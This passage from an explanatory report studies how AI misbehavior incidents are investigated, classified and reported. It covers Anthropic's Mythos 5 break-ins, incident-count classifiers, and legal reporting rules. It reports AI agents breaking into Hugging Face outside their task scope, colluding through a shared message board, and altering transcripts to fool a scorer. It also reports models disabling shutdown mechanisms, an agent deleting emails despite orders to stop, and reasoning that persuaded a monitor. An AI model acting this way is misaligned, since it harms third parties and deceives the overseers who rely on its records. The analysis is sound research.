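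A developer can also test whether training contributed to an incident by changing the training. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained one copy on more tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had removed some of these tasks from Mythos 5's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that training contributed to the incident, though Anthropic found no single root cause.

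Mythos 5's fixation on simulation may also have a less sinister explanation in its training. Many training tasks take place in imitation websites and applications. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. That would be a habit rather than a considered excuse, but it would still make the model more likely to continue.

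### What would have supported the July label

The July explanation, that the false prompt and the open network path were enough to account for the Mythos 5 incident, could be tested. If it was right, fresh copies of the model that also knew what the prompt said should have judged most of the evidence to be simulated. As signs that the environment was real weakened the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation, its attacks should have decreased. Its answers should have stayed much the same whether or not operators could read them, and other models should have behaved about as badly in a similar exercise. Anthropic did not run the first test in exactly that form, and the results of the other three counted against the July explanation.

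In other cases, testing supports a benign explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behavior disappeared when researchers told the models explicitly that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems.

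By that standard, parts of the July label are still justified. An explicit statement that the internet was real stopped Mythos 5's original plan, and clear signs that it lacked authorization mostly stopped Opus 4.7. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. A record should include the operational fault, but the July report was wrong to treat it as a reason to discount the models' conduct.

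The September label is also open to dispute. The tests establish a pattern of biased reasoning fairly well, but they don't establish that Mythos 5 knew the truth and argued itself out of it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain, like Summerfield and colleagues, that research on human-like misalignment relies on vague concepts and too few causal interventions. The resampling experiments address the lack of causal interventions better than most such work does, but any claim about what the model "really" believed still relies on vague concepts.

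### Limits of the investigation

In the replays, Anthropic restarted the models partway through their transcripts and followed them for only a few turns, such as five in the realism test on Mythos 5 and up to ten for the internal research model. The realism test began before Mythos 5 had published anything, but the internal research model had already broken into another company's system by the point where it stopped, so some of its misbehavior in the reruns may only be a continuation of what it was already doing. A full rerun from the first prompt would avoid this, but the original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and involved live websites that have since changed.

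Investigators can rerun an incident only if the developer or operator saved enough data. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets the minimum at the full message history and snapshots of the file system. Even these won't reproduce the responses of outside services, so another model may have to imitate those services.

Nearly every percentage in the September report also comes from a language model grader. Anthropic's staff designed the graders and read the outputs the graders flagged, but could not check everything by hand. A grader that is too strict will distort the individual figures but may not change the difference between two versions of a transcript. The comparisons are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates, as Anthropic advises. But Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded one Claude-based monitor, and it could influence a grader too. That would bias a comparison if an edit changed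 how convincing the reasoning was.

For establishing cause, the edited transcripts deserve more weight than the chain of thought or the follow-up answers, especially where they agree with a test that doesn't share their faults. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That experience is a reasonable ground for confidence in reading a result, but both methods depend on the model's own account, and it doesn't make that account more reliable. Relying on the chain of thought produced the July label. *Model Incrimination* also has no known right answer to check against, and likewise looks for agreement between independent experiments.

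Finally, Anthropic was investigating its own product. It chose which tests to run, how to word the questions and what to publish, and a finding of operational failure is less damaging to a company that sells models than a finding of misalignment. The July report came out one week after the transcript review began and used the less damaging label. The revision went against the company's interest, which makes it more credible. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it, and METR is to conduct an independent review with much wider access. But a reader with only the transcript can apply only the first of the five methods to the original incident.

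## How far classifiers agree, and how to file doubtful cases

Hardly any incident gets an investigation like the one into the Mythos 5 break-in. Most counts of deliberate misbehavior therefore depend on how well people or language models label public accounts, including how they label cases they can't decide.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues automated almost all the reading. They searched X for posts between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 that mentioned an AI system, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded 94.6 percent of them, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

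| Score | What the post contains | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing relevant, an obvious error or misuse, or a claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an ordinary explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an ordinary explanation less plausible, though the evidence is partial, the act is minor or the source is doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of a limited act | 152 |
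| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step or concealed conduct | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert conduct | 0 |

The two models had opposite default rules for doubtful cases. The researchers instructed the cheap model, "When in doubt, rate it higher." They instructed Opus 4.6 to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and to "default to mundane error" if it couldn't tell scheming from an ordinary mistake. Each rule suits its stage. Keeping an irrelevant post at the first stage requires only one more classification, but a relevant post discarded there is lost.

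The final count depends heavily on the cutoff. Almost three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left only 182. The score also mixes several questions, so a trivial act of defiance with a clear transcript can get the same 5 as a more serious one with a partial screenshot. Readers therefore can't treat the score as the probability that the model acted deliberately.

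Merging posts also caused some problems. One event, in which an agent deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, accounted for 112 posts. The software merged six unrelated cases of Claude deleting data, which a later review separated. The same review split five posts about Replit's agent into five incidents, although the study describes two of them as later reports of events already listed and a third as a roundup covering several companies. These errors hardly matter in a total of 698, but they would matter in a count of Replit's incidents.

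### What kappa measures

To check the scoring, two expert reviewers independently scored 52 posts, and nine language models scored the same posts three times each. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the results using kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

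Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two reviewers sort 1,000 records, each files 50 as deliberate, and they agree on 950. Their raw agreement is 95 percent, but two people who each flagged 5 percent of the records at random would be expected to agree on 90.5 percent, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Each reviewer flagged only 25 of the 50 records that the other flagged.

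For the 0-to-9 scale, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The two reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" agreement. Three other models were in that range, four showed "moderate" agreement, and one showed "fair" agreement.

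Opus 4.6 agreed with the average of the two reviewers' scores about as well as a third reviewer would have, so the result doesn't show that it judges these posts better than a person does. An average of two scores is steadier than either score alone, which makes it easier to agree with. If the reviewers' errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the average is 0.85 times that of a single reviewer's scores. A third reviewer exactly as good as the first two should then get about 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.85), or 0.76, against the average. The comparison may slightly overstate how well Opus 4.6 does, because the researchers chose it as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts.

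Weighted kappa also gives little weight to the disagreement that most affects the incident count. If one reviewer scores a post 4 and the other scores it 5, kappa barely falls, but only one of them counts it as an incident.

### Agreement and accuracy

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. All nine models showed almost perfect agreement across their own repeated runs, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.98. The model that had only fair agreement with the reviewers must therefore have made much the same misjudgments in each run.

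MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers and eight models classified 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent model, repeating its own labels only 69 percent of the time on average. But it was also among the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity of harm.

That baseline was low, with a weighted kappa between the two reviewers of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act, although they had read the same reports and followed the same instructions. On the causal taxonomy, which includes intent, every model matched the reviewers' consensus clearly more often than the reviewers had matched each other. MIT calls this taxonomy the easiest for the models. Another possible reason is low agreement between the reviewers, since the definition of intent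 doesn't specify whose goal counts.

Better instructions can raise agreement without adding evidence. When assigning EU risk levels, four of the eight models initially agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. MIT had Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and suggest clarifications to the prompt. With these clarifications, Opus 4.6 reached the human level of agreement, but it was tested on the same 10 incidents that were used to develop them. MIT plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents for future checks.

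In both studies, the people and the models judged from the same public accounts, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. If a screenshot omits the line in which a user approved a deletion, every reader may wrongly see defiance, and kappa will be high. Readers of the Mythos 5 transcript could likewise have agreed that the model made an honest mistake, because its chain of thought supported that reading. To measure accuracy, researchers need incidents whose cause they know in some other way, such as from resampling or because they trained the model to misbehave.

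A classifier also has to be very accurate when it is counting something rare. Only about one in 205 of the posts that Opus 4.6 scored reached the cutoff. If it wrongly passed one ordinary post in 400, about 460 of the 895 posts that reached the cutoff, or half, would be false alarms. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low.

### Confident about who, unsure about why

Lemieux and Abouzeid rated the evidence for 18 incidents from 2026, listed in 16 rows because some rows group related incidents. They rated their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions separately from their confidence that the stated reason is correct. They gave "high" confidence about the reason only to cases with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

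| Confidence | Rows: who acted | Rows: why |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 1 |
| High to medium | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 7 |
| Low | 1 | 8 |

The only "high" rating for cause went to academic experiments in which researchers controlled the conditions and pricing agents reached inflated prices without agreeing to. The matplotlib post got "low" for both who acted and cause, since its operator is still anonymous. Anthropic's break-ins got "high" for who acted and "medium" for cause, and only the explanation changed between July and September.

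These ratings are probably better than those a typical archive could produce. Lemieux and Abouzeid required a primary source for every incident, excluding those known only from press reports. They coded the incidents separately and then resolved their disagreements, but they give no agreement statistic, so it is unclear how often one coder chose "medium" when the other chose "low".

Accident investigators have been coding human causes for much longer. Aviation uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which, as Ezell and colleagues explain, sorts causes into four levels, from highest to lowest: organizational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for an unsafe act, and the act itself. At the lowest level, coders separate errors from violations, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule. This is roughly the same distinction that coders of AI incidents must make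 between ordinary failure and deliberate misbehavior.

Tests of HFACS in aviation and medicine have had mixed results. Coders tend to agree fairly well on the broad levels and less well on the finer categories. They usually work from a full investigation report, often with recordings and interviews, which gives them far more information than a post on X. People classifying AI incidents should expect at least as much trouble with fine distinctions, such as whether a model was reckless or reasoned in a biased way.

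### The observatory's later counts

The work on X posts continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 for the year so far. The observatory says that most cases did no significant harm but that a growing share are more severe.

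The observatory uses "loss of control" for any case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behavior, so many of these cases are less dramatic than the term sounds. In one, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its user could have the place.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, so the July figures may not be the record pace that The News International describes. If the observatory still counts in the same way, July roughly returned to the late-winter level after a much quieter June. The OECD's monitor repeated the record claim in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) and filed the whole month as a single "AI incident", whereas the observatory counted 300. The entry's machine-written explanation calls the harms "direct and significant", which is hard to reconcile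 with the observatory's description.

The earlier rise, from 65 incidents in the study's first month to 319 in its last, is harder to dismiss as classifier error. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7 times, and general complaints about AI grew 1.3 times. Even if all 65 of the first month's incidents were false alarms, and false alarms grew in line with the screened posts, the last month would have had only about 111 false alarms.

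But the rate of false alarms may have changed. If an agent misreads an instruction, the user may lose files, which looks much more like defiance than the useless answer a chatbot would give. As people switched from chatbots to agents, the same misunderstandings could have produced more posts that scored 5. The observatory also depends on people noticing an incident and posting about it, and most of this year's posts came from software developers. It says that it probably undercounts, which is likely true of the total, but the trend could still be wrong.

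### How a doubling can look flat

A default rule can hide a trend even if reviewers apply it perfectly. Suppose an archive has 1,000 records, 50 of them of deliberate misbehavior, and its reviewers file doubtful cases as errors. They catch 40 percent of the deliberate cases (their sensitivity) and file 98 percent of the others as something else (their specificity). They therefore label 39 records deliberate, of which 20 are deliberate and 19 are ordinary failures. The next year, the number of deliberate cases doubles to 100, but models have become better at concealment and sensitivity halves to 20 percent, so reviewers again catch 20.

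| Out of 1,000 records | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate cases | 50 | 100 |
| Deliberate cases filed as deliberate | 20 | 20 |
| Other cases filed as deliberate | 19 | 18 |
| Total filed as deliberate | 39 | 38 |
| Deliberate cases missed | 30 | 80 |

The published figure falls by one while the number of missed cases rises from 30 to 80. In each year, about half of the cases in the published figure are wrongly counted, even with 98 percent specificity.

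Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They often use the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (filed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first year, this gives (0.039 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.019 / 0.38, which is the correct 5 percent. For the second year, with a sensitivity of 20 percent, it gives 0.018 / 0.18, or 10 percent. But if nobody notices that sensitivity has fallen and the calculation still uses 40 percent, the result is 4.7 percent, and the archive reports a slight improvement.

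Small errors in the assumed specificity distort the estimate just as much. If the archive assumed a specificity of 97 percent, it would estimate 24 deliberate cases in the first year, and at 99 percent it would estimate 74. To measure specificity to within one percentage point, it would have to test its reviewers on about 750 failures known to be ordinary.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large collection of incidents known to be deliberate. Researchers could plant records from models they had trained to misbehave and count how many the reviewers caught. They would have to repeat this with every generation of models, and planted records might be easier to spot than real ones. Without a test like this, a flat count of deliberate incidents is very weak evidence that misbehavior isn't growing.

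### The price of each mistake

How sure should a reviewer be before filing a case as deliberate? That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the conduct was deliberate, c_FP the cost of wrongly calling an ordinary failure deliberate, and c_FN the cost of wrongly calling deliberate conduct an ordinary failure. Filing the case as deliberate costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and filing it as an error costs p × c_FN. "Deliberate" is therefore the cheaper label when

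p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed case and a false accusation are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 10 percent if a missed case is nine times as bad, and rises to 80 percent if a false accusation is four times as bad.

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a model misbehaved deliberately at 30 percent. A developer deciding whether to pull the logs should treat the case as deliberate, because a false alarm wastes an afternoon and a miss could leave a dangerous model in use. An archive deciding whether to state publicly that a company's model deceived its user should probably not treat it as deliberate. The developer and the archive can agree completely about the evidence and still choose different labels, so a label is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which decision it was meant for.

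### When coroners changed the standard of proof

Coroners in England and Wales have changed their rule for doubtful cases, and the results show the risk of comparing counts from before and after such a change. To record a suicide, a coroner has to find that the person intended to die, and the person can't be asked. According to the Scottish newspaper The Herald, the evidence had to establish this beyond all reasonable doubt until July 2018. Since then, it has only had to be more likely than not. The change came from a High Court ruling on the death of James Maughan, a prisoner, and the Supreme Court upheld it in November 2020.

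By the formula, a wrong finding of suicide counts as no worse than a missed one under the new standard. The old standard has no official percentage, but if it meant 95 percent, a wrong finding counted as 19 times as bad. That may have made sense when suicide was a crime and brought lasting shame on a family, but it also meant that officials trying to prevent suicides would see too few of them in the records.

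Recorded suicides rose substantially in 2018, as expected under a lower standard of proof, but the rise began in the months before the ruling. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) judged the new standard unlikely to be the only factor behind the recent changes in suicide rates. It did find signs that some deaths had moved between categories. Coroners' conclusions had shifted in the expected direction, deaths registered from certain accidental causes fell in 2019, and there were fewer hard-to-code narrative conclusions, in which the coroner describes what happened instead of choosing a category.

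With more years of data, ONS (2025) found that rates by year of registration had been slightly higher since the change, except in 2020, when the pandemic may have delayed coroners' work. The effect on the official total may be modest partly because that total already included deaths of undetermined intent among people aged 15 and over. If a coroner who would once have left such a case open now records a suicide, the total stays the same.

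Swinand (2024), in *The Potential Impact of Changes in Burden of Proof to Determine Suicide*, estimated a larger effect, an increase of about 8 to 20 percent in deaths attributed to suicide. He compared the change in England and Wales with that in Ireland, which had no such ruling, over the same period. This method assumes that the two places would have followed similar trends without the ruling. The rise in England and Wales began before the ruling, so something else may account for part of the difference.

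Delays made the figures even easier to misread. A death enters the registration figures only after the coroner has finished, and the wait has been growing. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, found that journalists and policymakers had quoted the rate of suicide registrations as if it were the rate of suicides. In response, ONS began to publish the dates of both death and registration and to explain the change of standard more clearly (ONS, *How suicide statistics are changing*, 2025).

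No coroner decided the same set of deaths under both standards, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the rule from a real change in suicides. An AI archive can easily avoid this problem if a model does the classifying. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could, for example, rescore their 183,420 posts with an instruction to resolve doubtful cases the other way. The gap between the two counts would show how much of the total depends on the default rule.

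### Three rules for doubtful cases

The example of 1,000 records can also be used to compare rules. Suppose that in the first year, 39 records look deliberate and 20 of them actually are. Another 206 are doubtful, and 25 of those are deliberate. The remaining 755 look like ordinary failures, and 5 of those are deliberate.

| Rule for doubtful cases | Filed as deliberate | Of these, wrong | Deliberate cases filed as errors | Left open |
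|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default to error | 39 | 19 | 30 | 0 |
| Default to deliberate | 245 | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| "Undetermined" | 39 | 19 | 5 | 206 |

One reason to file doubtful incidents as errors is that most of them are errors, 88 percent in this example. A false accusation can also damage a developer's reputation and send engineers to fix the wrong problem, and inflated counts give skeptics a good reason to ignore well-supported cases. A study with "scheming" in its title has to be especially careful about this, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues were right to choose this rule for their scoring. The rule's great weakness is that the better a model conceals its conduct, the more doubtful the case becomes and the more likely reviewers are to file it as an error.

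Filing doubtful cases as deliberate makes sense if missing a deliberate act does more than about seven times as much harm as a false accusation, because the doubtful group contains about seven errors for every deliberate act. That could easily be true of an agent that runs part of a power grid or has access to a developer's training systems. The rule also rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to produce the logs or rerun the model to get the label removed. Outsiders usually can't do either. But the rule would badly distort public statistics. The archive would report nearly five times as many deliberate cases as there were, and reviewers who saw four false alarms for every real case might well stop reading closely.

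Filing doubtful cases as "undetermined" avoids a false accusation without declaring the model innocent. It can also reveal changes that don't show up in the flat count of deliberate cases. Suppose that in the second year, better concealment leaves 70 of the 100 deliberate cases looking doubtful. The number filed as deliberate still drops only from 39 to 38, but the number filed as undetermined rises from 206 to about 241. This rise is weak evidence of better concealment, since a change in the quality of reports could also produce it, and it disappears if models learn to make sabotage look like an ordinary bug.

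The usual objection to an open category is that it will be misused. Reviewers can choose it to avoid a difficult judgment, and a developer can leave an embarrassing case there indefinitely. It can also easily become much larger than the category readers care about. In CSET's early annotations, "unclear" incidents outnumbered deliberate ones six to one. People who use the data may also merge the open category into another, as is done in the British suicide figures.

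Even so, "undetermined" is the best of the three rules for an archive, because it is the only one readers can undo. Someone who prefers to presume error can add the 206 open cases to the errors, and someone worried about missed misbehavior can add them to the 39. Once reviewers have spread the doubtful cases among the other categories, neither reader can separate them again. The archive does have to publish the 206 next to the 39, since people who see only the 39 will assume that the other 961 records were ordinary failures.

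## Who assigns the label, and what depends on it

An archive can leave a doubtful case open, but a company with a legal deadline has to decide whether to report it. In California, and in New York from January 2027, a developer may have to report an act if the model was deceiving the developer, but not if the model made a mistake. So someone has to judge why the model acted before knowing whether the law applies. The developer usually makes that judgment, and it holds the logs and often has the most to lose.

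### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and this leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk materializes, or a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured as a result.

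An incident can be of the fourth kind even if no harm occurs. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes this kind as a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine that company's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes another condition, that the model does this in a way that "demonstrates materially increased" catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

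Suppose an agent deletes a monitoring log. If it mistook the log for a temporary file, the deletion is a capability error and the clause doesn't apply. If it deleted the log to hide what it had done from its developer, a report may be due.

The exception for evaluations is sensible because developers run many tests that give models an incentive to deceive them, and reports on all of those would overwhelm the state office. But whether the exception applies depends on the evaluation's purpose, and often only the developer's own staff can say what that was.

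New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same clause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but doesn't have to.

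If a developer decides that an incident doesn't qualify, it files no report. The state therefore sees the cases in which a company concluded that its own model had deceived it, but not the borderline cases in which the company concluded that it hadn't.

The first version of the RAISE Act depended less on motive. According to Mondaq, its triggers included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. A developer would have had to establish what the model did and how bad the event could have become, but could have left the question of deception for later.

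The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, whether or not the model acted deliberately. The incident must directly or indirectly lead to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must then send updates and a final report, and must provide a root cause analysis. A company therefore decides whether to report before it investigates the cause, which seems the better order. The drawback is that no report is due when a model deceives its developer without causing any of these harms.

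### One borderline event under six rules

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and some of them also altered the records of their own actions. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found clear evidence of such alterations in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). All the alterations they found were small trials. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer, and in every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool that scorer, not a person.

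| Rule | What triggers a report | Is the tampering reportable? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Arguable | Whether a scorer is a control, and how grave the risk was |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Nearly the same | Arguable, once the law is in force | The same, but within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, first version | Unrequested behavior that suggests possible critical harm | Probably | How serious it could have become |
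| EU AI Act | Serious harm | No | Harm |
| Code of Practice | Serious incidents as in the Act, including cybersecurity breaches | Not by itself | Whether the break-in as a whole counts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A model hiding its actions from monitoring, except in structured testing | No | The setting |

Under SB 53, a developer could reasonably argue that the agents cheated like students who alter their working to get a better mark, but that a test scorer is hardly a safety control. Someone who wanted a report could answer that monitors and investigators read the same transcripts, so an agent that learns to forge them for a scorer has learned to forge them for those readers too. The evaluation exception probably wouldn't help the developer, because the benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, not whether it will lie about how it did so. The last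 condition is the hardest to judge because the alterations were trivial, but agents in the same group controlled parts of another company's production systems at the time.

EU law has another gap. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the model behind most of the intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on July 23, cites the intrusion as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion began in a structured test, so the bill probably wouldn't require developers to report it.

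The deadlines also leave little time to establish motive. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20. Under a 72-hour rule starting then, its first report would have been due on July 23, more than a month before Wijk and colleagues published their findings about motive on August 26. OpenAI would have had to base that report on an initial impression.

### Who gains from which label

Developers have reasons to prefer an ordinary explanation. They can fix a wrong setting in a day, while a model with bad goals may need retraining, and customers may wonder what else it will do. Developers also benefit from describing the behavior as common. OpenAI's report on the intrusion does this, accurately, when it describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that is present "in all current frontier LLMs".

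Sometimes, though, a developer is better off blaming the model. Doing so can shift attention away from management, and a model that outwits its makers sounds like a powerful product. The AI Incident Database lists press coverage of the intrusion next to the companies' own posts. OpenAI's post refers to "third-party impacts from misaligned models", which attributes the problem to the model, while the New York Times headline "OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security" attributes it to management.

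Liability also gives a company reasons both to label an incident deliberate and to avoid that label. Courts don't try models, so someone suing over a deleted database would normally have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. A permission that the company set wrongly is good evidence of that, and much easier to prove than a motive. The company could reply that nobody could have foreseen the model's conduct. That defense weakens each time the company records similar conduct as deliberate, so its lawyers have a reason to dislike the label in every earlier case. Victims can't sue under the RAISE Act, as IRMI notes, so they would have to rely on ordinary law. The state attorney general enforces the Act.

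Regulators and opposing lawyers can also demand internal documents. An engineer who writes "the model hid this from us" in a ticket gives them much stronger evidence than one who writes "unexpected behavior". OpenAI reports that it used outside counsel and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often arrange investigations this way after a security breach because US law protects much of the work done for lawyers from disclosure. Courts sometimes order its release anyway, but the most candid account of a cause may still be the least likely to reach an archive.

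A deployer whose agent ruins a customer's data will want to blame the developer's model, but if the deployer chose the permissions, each company can blame the other. A breached company also has a reputation to protect. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers, and being breached by what Fortune (2026) called "the first significant autonomous AI hack" is less embarrassing than being breached by an ordinary hacker. Still, Hugging Face did more than most victims to put facts on the record. It published a 23-page report when OpenAI had put out only brief updates, and Fortune described heavy pressure on OpenAI to follow. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its account to distinguish the campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents spent inside its systems.

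Outside evaluators depend on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

Evaluators also have a reason to find something alarming, because their work matters more if models are dangerous. One of the investigators wrote a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, with the subtitle "It's a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". That may well be right, but a person who has long expected such an event is probably quicker to see one, whether or not it is there.

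Campaigners and commentators can use either label. Groups that want limits on AI gain more if an incident is blamed on a scheming model than on a wrong setting, and the reverse is true for groups that oppose regulation. A day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, Willison (2026) described the intrusion as the strongest case yet that unequal access to advanced models was making software harder to secure. That conclusion has little to do with whether the model acted deliberately.

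Labels also outlast the evidence for them. In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what its models had believed during three earlier break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September assessment but still stated, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: who, but not why

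Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 95 percent of them ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cybersecurity filters were off in this case. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

The first public explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to their test. Willison wrote that the model had broken in to cheat "by stealing the answers", and OpenAI also concluded in its August technical report that the agents were looking for solutions online. Hugging Face's investigators had reached a similar view. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so they could get it to accept answers that many of them already had or could compute.

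Their evidence is a classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
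| Resetting the software that the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the investigators had to name one main motive per agent, about 60 percent sought the scorer and 30 percent sought solutions or other agents' records. An AI system did the sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it closely. They also say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The top two rows contain 97 and 89 agents, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears from the two reports.

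Even so, Wijk and colleagues' account seems to fit most agents better. Before the attack, the agents had spent most of their joint work making a cheat look legitimate. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to steal a solution. OpenAI's account still fits a substantial minority of the agents.

The difference affects how the incident is recorded, because stealing answers is reward hacking that harms a third party, while studying the scorer in order to fool it is preparation to deceive the developer's own process. The second is much closer to the clause in SB 53. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues report altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be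 true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

On any of these accounts, the agents' conduct meets the definition of deliberate misbehavior. Their instructions told them to use one specific flaw in the target software. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and one concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. A few declined or held back on ethical grounds. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did so.

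The setup also contributed. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. It also found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

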